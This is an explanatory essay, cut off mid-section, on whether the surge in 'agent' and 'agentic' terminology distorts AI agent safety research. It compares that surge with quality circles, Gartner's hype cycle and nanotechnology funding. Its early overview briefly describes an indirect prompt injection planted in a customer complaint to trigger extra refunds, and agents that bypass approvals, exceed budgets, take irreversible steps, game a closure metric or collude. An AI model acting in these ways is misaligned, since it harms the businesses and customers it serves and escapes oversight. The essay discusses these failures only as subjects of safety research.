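# How terminology booms may distort safety research on AI agents

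## What the claim says and what would have to be true

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Since about 2023, companies, universities and governments have applied the words "agent" and "agentic" to more and more products and projects. Web searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" began to climb in late 2022 and rose sharply from November 2024, according to *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority's research lab.

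A terminology boom is a rapid rise in the use of a term that outpaces growth in the work it describes. Some researchers suspect that this is happening with AI agents. Bent (2025) makes the complaint in the title of *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, and Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, asks whether the new vocabulary just relabels ideas that agent researchers have had for decades. If they are right, the boom may also harm safety research on agents, which studies how these systems cause damage and how to prevent it, though this is a hypothesis. Agents have also become far more capable over the same years, so the new vocabulary may simply reflect a change in the technology.

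### One refund system, three names

An online shop uses a language model to answer customer messages. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the program finds the order, checks the returns policy and refunds the customer. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide by Anthropic engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, describes this kind of customer support, in which an agent can read order histories and issue refunds, as one of two especially promising uses of agents.

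The shop could call its program a chatbot with tools, because the customer sees only a chat. Anthropic would call it a workflow if programmers fixed the order of the steps in advance, and an agent if the model chooses each step itself, such as checking the courier's records or offering a replacement. Anthropic calls both designs "agentic systems". *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts as an agent any component, with or without tools, that takes a prompt and returns a response. Bent's definition is narrower. It requires lasting effects on the surroundings, planning over several steps, and some memory of the current situation, and it treats a language model with tools as an edge case.

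A safety researcher who tests a chatbot mostly reads what it writes, checking whether the answer is false, abusive or dangerous and whether the model should have refused. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) explains why this stops working once the program can act. Refusal protects people when the harm is in the output, but an action is harmful when it goes beyond the authority somebody granted, and the output does not show what that authority was. For example, "Your refund is on its way" is a harmless sentence whether the shop owed the customer $30 or nothing. So the researcher also needs a list of what the program may do, a record of what it did, and a walled-off copy of the shop's systems to test it in. She can check the fixed paths of a workflow one by one, but she cannot list the paths beforehand when a model picks its own steps.

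All of this follows from the refund tool and from how the program selects its steps, not from what the program is called. If the shop renamed the program without changing its code, the right tests would stay the same. The claim is that the new name could still change the tests the researcher actually runs, the systems she compares the program with and the funding call she answers.

### How agents work and what their safety researchers study

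An agent works in a loop. It receives a request, and the model drafts a plan. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that another program carries out. The result comes back as text, and the model uses it to produce the next step. The loop ends when the task is complete or the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by more than 100 contributors with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, adds to its definition that all this happens "with little to no human oversight".

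Researchers who work on the safety of agents study several kinds of failure:

- Misuse, where a person asks an agent to do harm. *ASTRA* (2025) describes one test, SafeArena, with 250 harmful web tasks such as posting misinformation about vaccines on public forums.
- Hijacking by malicious text, which the field calls indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a product review. In the shop, a complaint might contain a line telling the program to refund the customer's last fifty orders as well.
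- Unsafe actions with no attacker involved. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) mentions agents that bypass required approvals, exceed their budgets for using tools, or take irreversible steps on too little evidence.
- Pursuit of the wrong goal. If the shop trains its program to close as many complaints as possible, the training may reward closing them over solving them.
- Interaction between agents. The shop's agent may one day haggle with the customer's agent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns of miscoordination, conflict, collusion and failures that cascade from one agent to the next.

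A research agenda is a published list of questions that its writers want others to work on. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, contains a short agenda for "agentic safety". The proposed work includes a taxonomy of agents' actions and their risks, a broader notion of harm that covers the real-life consequences of actions that look harmless, studies of how users misstate what they want, rules on liability, and better guardrails. Agendas matter here because their writers often have funders in mind. The Singapore group, for example, says it hopes to inform research funding. If a word can affect what gets funded, an agenda is a likely place for that to happen.

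### Four histories behind one rising curve

Suppose the number of papers with "agentic" in the title triples in two years. At least four changes could explain the increase, and the count would be the same for each.

Researchers may have started new work. For example, nobody needed a test for instructions hidden in product reviews until programs began to read reviews and act on them.

One possibility is relabeling, which means giving a new name to work or products whose content has changed little. The software company Salesforce is a clear example. It announced in its *Spring ’25 Release Notes* (2025) that the Einstein Data Library is now the Agentforce Data Library, "with no changes in functionality". It also renamed its assistant Einstein Copilot, as Fisher (2025) reported in *Salesforce Bids Farewell to Einstein Copilot, Now It’s Just Another Agent*. But at about the same time, Salesforce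 used the Agentforce brand for a new product, which Fisher also describes: Agentforce 2.0, a platform for building agents that carry out tasks on their own.

The number of "agent" papers may also rise because an old field has grown. Computer scientists have studied multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs share an environment, since the 1980s, according to *What is 'agentic AI'?*, a notice from the French computing laboratory LIRIS. If that field gains students and grants, it will produce more "agent" papers without anyone renaming their work.

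Finally, the technology may have changed enough to need a new word. OpenAI describes such a change at Zendesk, a customer-service software company. Zendesk's older bots guessed what a customer wanted and triggered a scripted dialogue. Its newer agents, which it was still piloting, plan a response and carry it out. OpenAI supplies the models, so this is a vendor's account of its own customer, but the difference in design is real and an outsider could check it.

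Counting uses of the word "agent" also has more basic problems. Bent points to two papers from the same AI conference that use the word in their titles for very different systems. One links language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trains programs to play hide and seek. Microsoft has also stopped calling human call-centre staff "agents" in its customer-service products, so that "AI agent" can refer only to autonomous software. The word could therefore become rarer in Microsoft's manuals even as the software becomes more common.

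The hardest cases are products that change gradually. Going by the dates in Darous, ChatGPT began in November 2022 as only a language model. OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023, memory from February 2024, and in June 2025 support for a common protocol that connects the model to a wide range of outside applications. It is hard to say on which of those dates it became an agent. CIANum's *AI in the Agentic Age*, a note by a French advisory council, calls agentic AI an evolution of software capabilities and infrastructure rather than a single breakthrough. That seems right, so for many products "renamed" and "changed" will both be partly true.

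### Three alleged harms and three conditions

The claim contains three accusations. The first is that the word "agent" obscures what systems can do. If it covers both a scripted help window and a program that runs unattended for a day, a finding about one is easy to misapply to the other, and Bent worries that officials will base policy on obsolete or incomplete definitions. The second is that evaluation is fragmented, meaning that studies of the same question use definitions and measures so different that nobody can combine the results. Bent blames the lack of a definition for the many competing benchmarks (standard tests), each built on its creators' unstated assumptions. The third is that projects get funded because they use the word, while more useful safety work goes unfunded.

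Bent argues from examples, mainly clashing definitions and mismatched papers. These examples show that confusion is possible, but they cannot establish how often it misleads anyone or how much harm results.

Each of these harms is real only if the name changed more than the content did, people responded to the name, and the result was worse than it would otherwise have been.

In one version of the shop example, the shop renames its chatbot an agent and changes nothing else. A safety researcher sees the word, picks a benchmark for agents and drops her usual checks for false answers. The program then misinforms customers about their legal rights, which the old checks would have caught. All three conditions hold, and the relabeling did harm. Different details would change that conclusion. If the refund tool arrived with the new name, the content changed too, and the new benchmark was a sensible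 choice. If the researcher chose her tests from the program's list of permissions, she would have chosen the same ones under any name. If the refund tool had been there all along, unnoticed until the word "agent" prompted her to look for it, the relabeling did some good.

The table sets out what would count against each condition for each harm.

| Alleged harm | Against "the name changed more than the content" | Against "people responded to the name" | Against "the result was worse" |
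|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred capability claims | Most systems under the new name do things their predecessors could not | Buyers, researchers and officials judge a system the same way with and without the word | Readers misunderstand at first but find out before they act |
| Fragmented evaluation | Agent benchmarks test actions that chatbot benchmarks could not | Test builders differ because their tasks differ, and would under any word | Earlier tests were just as hard to compare, or the variety catches faults that one standard test would miss |
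| Misdirected funding | The funded projects differ in method and subject from earlier ones | Reviewers give a proposal the same score with and without the word | The word brought in extra money, or moved money away from less useful work |

Nobody can rerun the years since 2023 without the word, so researchers can only approximate what would otherwise have happened. They can test otherwise identical product descriptions or grant proposals with and without the word, check whether benchmarks were already diverging before the boom, or compare funders who adopted the vocabulary with similar funders who did not. The comparison should also include the benefits of a loose word. Bent records the objection that strict boundaries could stifle creativity and exclude valuable research.

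### The rival explanation

Even if nobody had ever used the word "agentic", engineers would still have connected language models to browsers, memories and payment systems, and people would still have needed a name for the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025, along with their autonomy, and gives a reason to treat them separately from earlier systems: "they can act". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called the rise of agentic systems the most consequential shift of the past year. A person reads every reply from a chatbot, but an agent, Bengio said, can work on a problem for hours or days. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report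 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, drawing on the report Bengio chairs, says that the longer an agent works alone, the harder it is for a human to step in before a failure does damage.

Researchers would probably have developed new tests for agents whatever the systems were called. The Singapore document cites experiments in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language model running as a chatbot, so a laboratory that had tested only the chatbot would have had a gap in its evidence. The new tests would probably still have been hard to compare, since results can depend heavily on the tools, memory and setup around the model. Evidence about risk also tends to lag behind capability even without a change in terminology, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this evidence as slow to emerge and difficult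 to assess.

If the claim is true, funding would also have shifted. According to the Singapore document, doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents, which gives companies a commercial reason to fund research that removes those doubts.

Many people who make this case build or study agents for a living, and the Singapore document lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. But experiments found the gap in compliance, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. The rival explanation is the sensible default, so anyone claiming harm has to show that their explanation is better.

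Both explanations predict rising word counts, so the counts can't be used to decide between them. The explanations differ in what they predict for systems and projects that did not improve. If the technology explains everything, customers should treat the Agentforce Data Library exactly as they treated the Einstein Data Library, and a grant proposal should gain nothing from a new title. If the name matters in its own right, unchanged products and projects should gain buyers, citations or grants after adopting it. The explanations can both be true to a degree, since a real advance gives the owners of older products a reason to borrow its name. The question is then how much the name added to the effect of the technology, and the answer is quite possibly only a little.

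### Why look at earlier booms

A boom is hard to judge while it is still under way, because grants have years to run and nobody knows which benchmarks will last. Booms that have ended are easier to study. Around 1980, Western firms enthusiastically took up quality circles, small groups of employees who met to fix problems in their own work. Governments later built funding programmes around the word "nanotechnology". In cases like these, a historian can see which budgets moved, whether people responded to the name or to the thing itself, and what happened to the work once the name lost its appeal. These cases also suggest mechanisms that are easy to miss in a current boom.

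Past terminology booms cannot settle whether the current one distorts safety research on agents. People mostly remember a word's spread as a boom if it later led to disappointment. Words that spread just as fast but lasted, because the technology was real, are left out, so a list of past booms makes disappointment look more common than it is. The past cases also differ from agents in a way that matters for the rival explanation, that the term spread because the technology improved. Quality circles could do much the same things in 1985 as in 1980, while agents in 2026 do things that no agent could do in 2023. Finding a mechanism in an old boom is therefore only a reason to look for evidence of it in the case of agents.

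## Quality circles: how a management fashion rises and falls

A quality circle is a group of employees who investigate a problem at work and propose a fix to management. In a kettle factory, a circle might ask why so many lids came off the line loose. Western managers took the idea from Japan, whose manufacturers were winning customers from theirs. Lawler and Mohrman, two management researchers who studied American circles in a range of settings, reported that most companies adjusted the format to suit themselves. They also concluded that managers were using circles for some purposes that were "doomed from the start".

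Nearly a third of US organizations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982, and Lawler and Mohrman put the figure at 90% for the Fortune 500. By 1987, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 adopters had dropped them. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, presents these figures alongside two measures of how much people talked about circles. The number of articles in ABI Inform, a database of business publications, climbed steeply in the early 1980s, began falling after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. The thickness of the International Association of Quality Circles' annual conference proceedings followed a similar bell-shaped curve.

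British circles seem to have lasted somewhat better. *Quality Circles in the UK* covers 27 companies that had some of the country's earliest programmes. The companies were first contacted in 1981 and surveyed again in 1985. Forty per cent of the programmes were clearly still running, mostly where senior managers were committed and trade unions were receptive or at least indifferent.

Abrahamson reserves the term "management fashion" for a passing shared belief, spread by people who make a living from management ideas, that a technique is at the forefront of progress. He defines it this narrowly because a bell-shaped curve can have other causes. A regulator might require a technique and later withdraw the requirement, or a technique might solve a problem that then goes away.

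### The market for new techniques

According to Abrahamson, shareholders, staff and customers expect a manager to run the organization efficiently, but it is often unclear what the organization should aim for or how to get there. The manager can reassure them by using techniques they already believe to be efficient. They also expect the manager's methods to keep improving, so a technique that reassured them five years ago may now look stale. A management technique therefore has to look both efficient and new, whereas clothes only have to look beautiful and modern.

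Consulting firms, management gurus, business publications and business schools supply the techniques. Abrahamson calls them fashion setters. He describes their work in four stages, which he adapts from research on how publishers, record companies and film studios bring artists' work to a mass audience:

1. Creation. Somebody invents a technique or revives a forgotten one. Abrahamson thinks that practising managers may come up with most of the real innovations.
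2. Selection. Fashion setters pick the few techniques that they expect managers to want. Abrahamson admits that researchers know almost nothing about how they choose.
3. Processing. They build an argument that companies are falling short in some important way and that this technique is the best remedy. Some of these arguments are good. Solid research supported job enrichment, which redesigns jobs to make them more satisfying. The weakest argument for quality circles was that Japanese firms had used them during Japan's boom, so American firms that did the same would get a boom too.
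4. Dissemination. They spread the argument through magazines, books and journals. Abrahamson cites a study of hospitals in which press coverage of one technique, matrix management, correlated with its adoption.

Managers also influence the fashion setters. Abrahamson illustrates this with the rounded car bodies of the 1980s. When some customers bought them, others came to like rounder cars, and designers learned that next year's model could be rounder still. In the same way, the popularity of quality circles showed that techniques for improving quality would sell, and several more followed under the heading of total quality management.

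Managers' demand for new techniques is partly psychological. They want to look original without looking odd, and a run of disappointing results makes them more open to miracle cures. Prestigious companies also have less reason to keep a technique once ordinary companies have it. But demand also comes from real problems, such as tougher competitors, fussier customers or labour disputes. American managers in 1980 had good reason to worry about quality. Critics tended to overlook this half of the theory, and Abrahamson (1996), in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, replied that fashions deserve serious attention "precisely because they are not only sociopsychological phenomena".

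So the theory allows for the rival explanation of the agent boom, a real change in technology. A fashion in Abrahamson's sense may or may not work. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, since almost any rise in popularity will have some mixture of the two causes. The 1996 article sets out nine propositions but does not test them.

### Excitement first, reasons later

In *Management Fashion* (1999), which shares its main title with the 1996 article, Abrahamson and Fairchild returned to quality circles as a case study. They followed the technique through the articles that promoted or attacked it, and used a computer to count emotional and reasoned words. The computer classified each word without regard to context, so "a miracle" and "hardly a miracle" would probably have scored the same.

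While quality circles were gaining popularity, articles about them were emotional and enthusiastic but contained little reasoning. During the decline, the articles became calmer and more qualified. Abrahamson and Fairchild see this as a sign of superstitious learning, in which people feel they are learning but connect actions with the wrong results. For example, a manager might conclude from Japan's success that circles had caused it.

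They trace the rise to several forces that happened to coincide. One was anxiety or excitement shared across many companies, which loosened their usual caution. Another was the simplified reasoning about Japan. The third was the gap in the market left by the collapse of job enrichment, the technique that came just before quality circles in the sequence they identified. The length and shape of the wave also depended on who was writing, because different groups of promoters started and stopped writing at different times.

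The change of tone is suggestive, but it comes from a single technique, which failed. Writers on any new subject have little evidence at first and more later, so articles about a technique that worked might also have become calmer. Comparing quality circles with a technique that companies kept would show whether early excitement predicts a collapse.

*Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?* (Spell, 1999) used publication data to trace five fashions: benchmarking, pay for performance, quality circles, peer review and management by objectives. The results supported the hypothesis that fashions appear earlier in the popular press than in the academic literature. Some also appeared in one specialism before spreading through management publications generally.

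But publication dates are weak evidence about who influenced whom. Academic journals are slow, so a professor who had an idea on the same day as a journalist would still publish it later. Wording is better evidence. Abrahamson describes a 1988 study of writing about corporate culture, which suggested that the popular press had shaped academics' language rather than the reverse. He notes, though, that the academics may have borrowed the language deliberately so that managers would read their work.

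Counting two kinds of word across several waves is one way to see whether successive fashions leave a lasting trend or just replace one another. "Rational" words such as "efficiency" and "forecast" treat work as something to measure and organize, while "normative" words such as "commitment" and "belonging" appeal to employees' feelings. The table gives the ratio of the two in 12,174 article abstracts published between 1971 and 2000.

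| Technique, in order of its wave | Rational words for each normative word |
|---|---|
| Management by objectives | 2.3 |
| Job enrichment | 1.2 |
| Quality circles | 1.3 |
| Total quality management | 1.8 |
| Business process reengineering | 2.2 |

From job enrichment onwards, the ratio rises with every new technique. It did not drift upward during any single technique's life, so the shift came from one fashion replacing another. That could be a lasting trend, but reengineering's ratio ended up close to that of management by objectives, which looks just as much like a swing back and forth. Four numbers in random order would also rise in sequence one time in 24, so I would not put much weight on the pattern.

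In the same abstracts, the vocabularies of techniques that directly followed each other overlapped by about 65%, compared with 77% for techniques further apart. Overlap here is the number of shared words divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary. Promoters may be choosing words that set the new technique apart from the one it replaces. If so, new vocabulary is poor evidence of new content, because promoters would want it whether or not the content was new.

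### Reputation without the technology

It is hard to tell from quality circles whether managers were responding to the name or to the meetings. Wang (2010) found a better way to separate the two, using fashions in information technology. The study combined ten years of press coverage with the annual technology budgets of 109 large companies. The companies that appeared in articles about a fashionable technology were not always the ones that spent money on it.

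Companies that the press associated with a fashion gained better reputations and paid their executives more in the near term, but they did not perform better. Companies that invested in fashionable technology also had better reputations and paid their executives more. They performed worse at first, but their performance improved later.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* reports that when a company's association in the press with a fashionable technology rose by 1%, its reputation score in the list of America's Most Admired Companies rose by 0.52% the next year. This was true even of companies that had not invested in the technology at the time. Each $1 million of investment correlated with a gain of 0.66 points on a scale of 1 to 10. That figure cannot hold for large sums, since about $14 million would then take a company from the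 bottom of the scale to the top.

These are correlations, and well-run companies may attract both admiration and press coverage. The one-year delay makes it less likely that reputation drove the coverage, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Still, this is the most direct evidence in the management literature that a company can benefit from the name of a management technique without using the technique.

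A common objection to this approach is that counting articles measures how much people talk about an innovation, not how much they use it. Wang argues elsewhere that talk affects use, because organizations are more likely to adopt an innovation when its concept is popular in discussions of technology. If so, article counts also measure one cause of adoption.

The objection is stronger when coverage is falling. *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts* (Aksom, 2022) argues that when coverage of a popular technique falls, companies may have come to take it for granted while the press has moved on to something newer. Few magazines now run enthusiastic articles about spreadsheets, for example, but offices still use them. There is separate evidence that the use of quality circles fell along with the coverage, but the abandonment rate of more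 than 80% may overstate how much of the practice disappeared. A company that folded its circles into a total quality programme might truthfully tell a survey that it no longer had quality circles, although the same workers still met to discuss the same faults.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Many people in technology know a different curve, the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner uses to plot expectations of a technology against time. After a breakthrough or product launch, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and settle on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner says the method shows how a technology will evolve and suggests that clients use it to decide how early to invest.

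*Scrutinizing Gartner´s hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) describes Gartner's hype cycle as a combination of a burst of excitement that rises and fades and the S-curve of technical progress, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The hype cycle differs from management fashion theory mainly in that it includes a recovery. Abrahamson's curve for quality circles ends where it began, and fashion setters move on to another technique. His theory also explains who makes a technique popular and what they gain from it, which the hype cycle leaves out.

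Steinert and Leifer examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested three of these, tidal power, photovoltaic generation and a cleaner way of burning coal, against counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and recommended that Gartner build a mathematical model to quantify its analyses. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and also found inconsistencies.

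The curve does not plot a measured quantity, so an analyst who puts AI agents at the peak is mostly expressing an opinion. The chart cannot show that a fall is coming, let alone a recovery. Gartner is also what Abrahamson calls a fashion setter, and its chart may influence the trend it describes, since clients who wait for the trough before they invest will help to deepen it.

### Did the name do any harm?

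Quality circles are a poor fit for the first of the three conditions, that the name changed more than the content. A company that started circles was usually doing something new, because it gave workers time to meet and asked for their ideas. Some companies may have adopted little beyond the word, since managers, according to the theory, sometimes settle for appearances. But an adoption rate of 90% doesn't show how many did, because a company could count as an adopter whether it had one circle in one factory or a programme covering its entire workforce.

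People clearly responded to something, but excited articles about circles could reflect enthusiasm for the name, the technique or Japan. Wang gives better evidence that a label can spread without its content and that people reward the label anyway. Some companies gained in reputation from a technology they had not invested in.

The last condition is that the result was worse than it would otherwise have been. Showing this would require comparing adopters with similar companies that never tried circles, or that spent the same effort on something else. Abandoning a technique isn't proof of harm. A company that dropped circles after three years lost some working hours and perhaps some of its employees' goodwill, but it may also have fixed some minor defects. Some programmes survived in Britain, so at least some managers probably thought circles were worth keeping.

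In Wang's study, the companies with press coverage performed no better, which does not mean they performed worse. Their shareholders paid executives more without any gain in performance, a real but modest cost. For the companies that invested, performance dipped before it improved, so anyone who judged those investments after a year would have called them a mistake. Research funded during a boom is easy to misjudge in the same way.

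### What could carry over to researchers

Researchers have to appear both rigorous and original, a pressure close to the one Abrahamson describes for managers. He uses science as his model of a field that expects constant progress by standards that keep changing. A research project may take a decade to show its value, so until then universities and funders rely on other signs, which could include a fashionable topic.

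There is some evidence that academics follow fashions among practitioners. When a management journal devoted an issue to total quality in 1994, two contributors wrote that "we risk losing our credibility as management theorists by ignoring TQ". *Fashion waves in information systems research and practice* (2009) applied Abrahamson's theory to computing in organizations and found short-lived bursts of interest among researchers that closely paralleled those among practitioners. Both examples also have an innocent explanation. The two contributors also mentioned total quality's importance in practice, and scholars of organizations ought to study what organizations do. Likewise, safety researchers should turn to agents when companies start to deploy them.

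Peer review should make simple relabeling harder. A referee can ask how a new benchmark for agents differs from last year's benchmark for chatbots with tools, and can reject the paper if they barely differ. A company that appears in a magazine article about a new technology faces no such check. But referees also judge whether a paper is timely, and they work in the same field as the author, so they may share their colleagues' beliefs about what is at the forefront.

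Citations may have the opposite effect. Researchers find papers by searching for words, and people who search for "agentic" could miss a good study of "autonomous software". In that case, it is sensible for an author to adopt the popular term, and the term spreads even if nobody is fooled by it. The management studies don't show how large this effect is in safety research, so it would have to be measured there.

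The decline of a fashion would probably look different in safety research too. A manager who picks a bad technique eventually sees the effect in the company's accounts. Researchers' citations, jobs and grants come largely from people who may share their beliefs and from funders who may favour a broad label for their own reasons, so mistakes could last longer. However, published results remain available after a fashion ends, unlike disbanded quality circles. A sound test of whether a program exceeds its permissions is still useful when the word in its title is no longer popular.

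Spell's sequence, with the popular press first and the journals later, is the part of the quality-circle pattern least likely to apply to AI. Abrahamson and Piazza (2020), in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age*, observe that social media has radically changed how people find new practices and how those practices spread. In AI, the same person also often promotes an idea, as a consultant would, and adopts it, as a manager would. Laboratories that sell agents employ people who write safety papers about them, and those people can announce a paper online the day they finish it. Whether a word appears first in the press or in the journals will therefore reveal much less about who is following whom.

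## Nanotechnology: a label that drew research money

Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to safety research on AI agents than quality circles are, because governments paid for much of it and the money went to researchers. Companies that tried quality circles paid for them out of their own budgets.

The US government's definition of nanotechnology has three parts: research at lengths of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), structures whose size gives them new properties, and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale. A definition based on size alone would include a fourth-century glass cup in the British Museum, which owes its unusual optical properties to tiny particles of gold and silver. The cup fails the test of control because its particles are scattered at random. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a history of how the field won its American funding, uses the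 cup as an example and suggests that a flexible definition helped nanotechnology's advocates.

### From molecular machines to a budget line

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for extremely precise machining. It reached the public through *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines no bigger than a protein that could build almost any object molecule by molecule. In 1992 he told a Senate hearing led by Al Gore that this control over molecules could become the basis of cleaner, more efficient manufacturing.

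Most scientists who worked at this scale saw no need for the word "nanotechnology". Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer won a Nobel Prize in 1986 for a microscope that shows individual atoms, and in their acceptance speech they described the work as surface science and did not mention nanotechnology. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, use the speech to show that the label came later than the achievements now listed under it. They also mention that Britain's National Initiative on Nanotechnology, started in 1986, failed to interest industry.

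In the late 1990s Mihail Roco, an adviser at the National Science Foundation (NSF), brought together the American agencies that were already funding nanoscale research. He dropped the idea of molecular machines but kept the promise of a new industrial revolution. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in early 2000.

*Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) reports that funding for the National Nanotechnology Initiative grew from $270 million at its start to $961 million in 2004. Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion from 2001 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The 2025 budget request brought the total to more than $45 billion, according to *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden’s 2025 Budget*, by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

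These totals depend on what agencies choose to count. The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2021 Budget* gave a total of just over $31 billion, including that year's request. Four more years at the 2025 rate of $2.2 billion would bring the total to about $40 billion, not $45 billion. Either the agencies spent much more than they had requested or they counted more of their existing work as nanotechnology.

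By the early 2000s, the label "nanotechnology" covered a lot of ordinary science. *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (Milojević, 2012) sorted nanotechnology papers from 2000 to 2004 by the journals that published them. Journals of condensed matter and applied physics published the largest share, 16%, followed by general materials science and analytical chemistry. Only about 5% of the papers appeared in journals devoted to nanotechnology.

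### Drexler's complaint and Jones's reply

In June 2003 Drexler complained that nanotechnology had become "little more than a marketing term" for work that scientists had been doing for decades. *“Nano” a Gigantic Label*, the Military.com article that quotes him, also quotes Mark Ratner, who said that researchers in small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science were using the word to dress up their work. Drexler had reason to be bitter, because little if any of the new money was going to molecular machines. Disappointment is a less likely explanation for Ratner's remark, since he had written a book that introduced nanotechnology as the next big idea.

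Drexler (2004) developed the complaint in an article in *Nanotechnology*. He argues that a much broader definition let specialists use the glamour of machines that build atom by atom to promote unrelated research. In his account, the leaders of the resulting coalition then tried to narrow the definition again to exclude the machines. Rip and Voß, who describe the same struggle more neutrally, say that once the label brought money, it mattered who could use it, and mainstream scientists began to call Drexler's programme science fiction.

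In *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the British physicist Richard Jones says the story that chemists hijacked Drexler's funding is misleading at almost every point. He estimates that the United States does only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research, and says the quarrel hardly matters in China, Korea or Japan.

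Social scientists at Lancaster University once asked Jones what would happen if the funding ran out and the word "nano" doomed any grant application. He first thought that scientists would relabel their work again and carry on as before. On reflection, he decided that two changes would last, which he describes in *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*. Academic scientists had got used to working across disciplines. They had also come to value making things that do something, even things far from being products, over testing theories and characterizing materials.

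In a comment under the post, Jones adds that in the industries he knows best, such as chemicals and household products, much of today's nanotechnology continues earlier colloid and polymer science. So he thinks the label changed how scientists behaved even though much of the work was old. People who argue about whether nanotechnology was "really" new tend to miss that combination.

### How an umbrella term hardens

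Rip and Voß study what they call umbrella terms, broad labels that link varied research to a promise that policymakers and funders care about. An umbrella term starts when scientists present a new line of research as an answer to some public concern, choosing words that suit the political agenda. Rip and Voß compare this to a sales proposal, and many such proposals fail.

Officials have to justify research budgets by pointing to problems or opportunities, so they look for promising fields and sometimes help create them. A term catches on when it is useful to both officials and researchers. A chemist can put "nanotechnology" in a grant application, and a minister can put it in a speech about jobs, without the two agreeing on exactly what it covers.

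Rip and Voß say that supply and demand then "clinch". For nanotechnology this happened when Clinton announced the American initiative in 2000. Other governments compared their spending with America's and argued that they must not fall behind. Scientists used the word more emphatically in their proposals. Research centres added it to their names, though some had begun to do so before the initiative. There were 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998. By 2010 publishers had launched 165, of which 142 were still running.

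By this stage the term is hard to avoid because programmes, degrees and institutes are named after it, and a scientist who refuses to use it may lose access to them. People also gradually forget the arguments about what the term should include, so later users take its boundaries for granted.

The label gives scientists what Rip and Voß call a protected space. In the early 2000s, funders were fairly indiscriminate, and researchers could follow their own interests under the label. New fields often need such protection because they have few results at first and existing disciplines control most of the money.

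But funders can also hold researchers to the promises that won them the money. In the late 2000s politicians wanted value for money, and laboratories came under pressure to provide it. NanoNed, a Dutch research consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010, presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on work related to the risks of nanotechnology. A label can therefore increase funding for safety research as well as reduce it.

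A strong label can also keep people committed to a promise despite bad news. Rip and Voß cite Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway" of the 1990s. When projects under that name failed, governments blamed the circumstances and funded more projects instead of reconsidering the promise.

Rip and Voß's account explains a lot, but it is a history of only two cases, written by people who took part in both fields. They admit that nobody can recognize a clinching event until afterwards. In their other case, sustainability research, the labels "sustainability science", "earth system science" and "global change research" competed and none won, yet programmes and institutes still got funding. A single dominant label seems to help a field attract money, but it isn't necessary.

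### Why the rise to 80% is ambiguous

The best-known figure on how much of the work was merely renamed comes from Arora, Youtie and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology*. They found that the share of nanotechnology papers using a word beginning with "nano" rose from under 10% in the early 1990s to nearly 80% by 2010. A paper can belong to the field without using such a word, for example if it is about quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals.

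Suppose the field published 1,000 papers in the first year, 100 of them with the prefix, and 20,000 in the last year, 16,000 of them with it. The share with the prefix could rise from 10% to 80% in this way whether or not anyone renamed existing topics. The older topics might have grown from 900 papers to 4,000 without changing vocabulary, while the other 16,000 papers dealt with new subjects such as carbon nanotubes. Or the topics might have stayed the same, and 14,000 of the later papers might use a prefix that similar papers would once have left out. Growth on this scale is realistic, since Milojević found that the number of nanotechnology papers published each year rose more than twentyfold between 1981 and 2004.

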